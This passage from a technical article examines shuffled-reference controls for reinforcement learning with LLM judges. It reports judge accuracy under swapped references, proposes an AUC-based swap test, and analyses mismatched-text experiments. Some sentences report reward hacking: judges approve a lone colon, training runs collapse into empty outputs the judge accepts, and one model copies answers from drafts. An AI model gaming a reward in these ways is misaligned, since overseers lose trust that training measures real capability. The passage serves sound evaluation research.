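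Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced reference answers with wrong ones, then wrote one candidate answer to agree with the original reference and another to agree with the replacement. A judge that follows instructions should accept the candidate that agrees with whichever reference it receives. Half the candidates agree with the reference given, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would be right 50% of the time. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the dataset, and a plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote.

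| Judge | Original, random-swap set | After random swap | Original, plausible-swap set | After plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking mode | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

After the references were randomly swapped, Qwen-2.5-72B did worse than it would have by always giving the same verdict. Its 64.9% error rate is the average of its error rates on matching and non-matching candidates. Neither of those rates can exceed 100%, so each must be at least 29.8%. The judge therefore accepted at least 29.8% of the originally correct answers even though they contradicted the swapped reference.

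With a judge like this, shuffling the references leaves much correct information in the reward. The shuffled run may improve nearly as much as the true one, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that training didn't need correct answers, when the judge had supplied them. The judge can also reject answers that match a false reference, so the reward can fail to teach that reference. Lee and colleagues found the largest drop when both the reference and the candidate gave the swapped answer.

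Changing the judge's instructions helped only partly. On SciQ with random swaps, a more direct prompt cut GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. Choosing a better judge helps more, as the last two rows of the table show. Plausible wrong labels are also safer than random ones here. The advice for Conditional Expectation Reward is the reverse, because there a plausible label may earn the right answer partial credit. Withholding the question would leave the judge only two texts to compare, but this needs its own test and will fail for answers such as "the second one", which make no sense without the question. Lee and colleagues studied question answering and did no training, so their error rates may not carry over to mathematics.

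Some rewards from a judge depend on neither the reference nor the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approve a response that is only a colon. Swapping the reference will not remove that reward, so the model could learn to exploit it in both the true run and the shuffled run.

### A swap test on stored outputs

Much of this can be checked for the cost of scoring some text:

1. Sample several outputs per problem from the starting model, save them, and mark each one right or wrong using the true answer.
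2. Score every saved output twice with the exact training reward, once with the true reference and once with the swapped one.
3. Within each problem, compare the order of the two sets of scores. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.
4. For each set of scores, take every pair of one right and one wrong output and find the share of pairs in which the right one scores higher, counting ties as half. This is the AUC. A value of 0.5 means that the score doesn't separate right from wrong.

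For a reward of 0 or 1, the AUC is (1 + J)/2, so it extends Youden's J to graded scores. Yu and colleagues used the AUC to compare rewards under true references, with human markers and eight outputs per problem. A rule-based verifier reached 0.95 on mathematics but 0.61 on general questions. The swap test adds a second set of scores to that procedure.

Here is an invented group of four outputs to one problem, with invented scores.

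| Output (invented) | Right? | Score, true reference | Score, swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ends with a short clear answer | Yes | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B, rambles before answering | Yes | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C, trails off | No | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| D, ends with a short clear answer | No | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The true reference orders the outputs A, B, C, D and the swapped one orders them A, D, B, C, which gives a rank correlation of 0.4. With the true reference, both right outputs (A and B) rank above both wrong ones (C and D), so the AUC is 1. With the swapped reference, three of the four right-wrong pairs are still ordered correctly and only B ranks below D, so the AUC is 0.75.

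The swapped reference contains no information about this problem, but its scores still favour the right answers because output C is both wrong and unfinished. Without C, A scores higher than D and B scores lower than D, so the AUC drops to 0.5. Recomputing the AUC among outputs of similar length and form is a good way to see what a swapped reference rewards.

How much these scores matter depends on how the trainer normalizes them. If it only subtracts the mean, right outputs score 0.50 higher than wrong ones under the true reference and 0.125 higher under the swapped one, a quarter as much. If it also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the gaps are 1.86 and 1.10, so the swapped reference still pushes the model towards right answers 59% as strongly as the true one.

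Four outputs are too few to draw a conclusion from. A real test should average over at least a few hundred problems that have both right and wrong outputs, repeat the swap several times, and resample whole problems to get a confidence interval. It also helps to write one extra output per problem that gives the swapped answer. If that output doesn't score well against the swapped reference, the reward isn't reading the reference properly.

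If the two sets of scores nearly always agree, the shuffled run will begin with nearly the same updates as the true run and may not be worth doing. If the swapped AUC is well below 0.5, the false references tend to give correct answers lower scores than wrong ones, so part of any difference between the runs will come from that harm rather than from the benefit of true answers. With an AUC near 0.5, the reward could still train other behavior, so the experimenter should check whether the swapped score follows length. Yu and colleagues found an average correlation with length of only −0.06 under true references, but the correlation may differ under swapped ones.

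The test covers only the starting model's outputs, which change during training. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% as the model generating them became stronger. In another study they cover, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly because the models learned to produce empty outputs, which the judge approved. A stored sample might contain no empty outputs, so the test could miss this failure. With VeriFree, RLPR and Conditional Expectation Reward, the model being trained also computes the score, so the reward itself changes with every update. The test also leaves out VeriFree's direct training on the reference. Because it checks only rewards, it can't show whether the accuracy gain depends on true answers.

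### When the mismatched text is an input

In two recent experiments, a model improved even when given text from the wrong problem. In both, the mismatched text was part of a prompt and no reward compared outputs with it, so the experiments resemble shuffled-reference controls but are not examples of them.

*Shuffled OPSD* (Zheng and Dou, 2026) studies on-policy self-distillation, in which a student model learns from a frozen copy of itself, the teacher. The student writes a solution from the problem alone. The teacher reads the problem together with a worked solution and gives probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and no program checks the final answer.

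In the mismatched condition, the teacher for problem i received the question and solution of problem i + 111 from a set of 29,434 problems. Another condition scrambled the words of the student's problem, and another scrambled both the student's problem and the worked example. The table gives average accuracy over 12 attempts at each of 90 competition problems.

| Condition | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
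|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.74% | 60.00% | 60.65% |
| Teacher sees the matching solution | 39.26% | 61.95% | 63.06% |
| Teacher sees an unrelated worked example | 38.80% | 62.50% | 63.33% |
| Unrelated example, problem words scrambled | 42.78% | 63.06% | 64.44% |
| Unrelated example, both texts scrambled | 40.37% | 62.41% | 62.87% |

Replacing the matching solution with an unrelated one changed accuracy by at most 0.55 points, or about six of 1,080 attempts. Each condition had a single training seed, so differences this small mean very little in either direction. The references also differ in form because the unrelated example includes its question.

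The gain remained after the swap, but the teacher was still using the unrelated example's text, since scrambling its words lowered accuracy by 0.65 to 2.41 points. In a separate test on the smallest model, where the problem was removed from both prompts, also removing the worked example lowered accuracy from 41.76% to 37.78%. Zheng and Dou did not remove the example while keeping the problem, so we don't know how much an unrelated example adds in the ordinary setting.

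Part of the gain may come from the teacher running in Qwen3's thinking mode, which produces longer reasoning, while the student did not. With no worked example, that difference alone made the 4B teacher's predictions diverge from the student's by 0.206 nats. An unrelated example without thinking mode made them diverge by 0.042 nats. Turning thinking mode off for the smallest model's teacher, again with the problem removed, lowered the score by 2.78 points. The student may therefore have learned mainly to reason as the model does in thinking mode, and Zheng and Dou also tested it in that mode.

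*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* put mismatched text in the student's own prompt. It trained Mathstral-7B on about 8,800 problems, each shown with a draft solution from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The comparison runs varied whether the draft was correct and whether it was written for that problem. The figures are for MATH-500, and where a run has a single figure, it is an average over 10 seeds.

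| Draft in the training prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.20% |
| None | 70.82% |
| Wrong, for this problem | 70.36% |
| Right, for another problem | 69.02% |
| Wrong, for another problem | 71.98% |
| Right, for this problem | Peaked at 57.2%, then fell to about 36% |

In every trained run, the verifier scored the model's answer against the true answer to the problem it was given, so the swap did not change how the reward was computed. Ordinary training without drafts produced 16.62 of the 17.78 points gained by the best run, and the mismatched wrong drafts added 1.16. That addition looks real but small. The paper reports a spread of ±0.80 for the best result, labeled a 95% interval in one place and a standard deviation in another. The reported p-value of 0.0015 for the comparison with matched wrong drafts is consistent with a standard deviation, which would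 put the 95% interval for the 1.16 points at about 0.4 to 1.9. The best run also scored higher than the run without drafts at all five late checkpoints.

The last row of the table shows why the location of the text matters. The model was shown a correct draft for the same problem, which contained the true answer. It learned to copy that answer and then did badly on tests without drafts. All of the same study's other runs used true answers in the reward, which may have been essential to them.

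Before treating results like these as evidence about reference binding, it helps to check in the code whether the swapped text enters a prompt or the scoring function. A binding test for the draft experiment would leave every draft in place and shuffle the answers the verifier uses. Self-distillation has no such answers to shuffle, so an unrelated worked example can test only how relevant the teacher's context needs to be.
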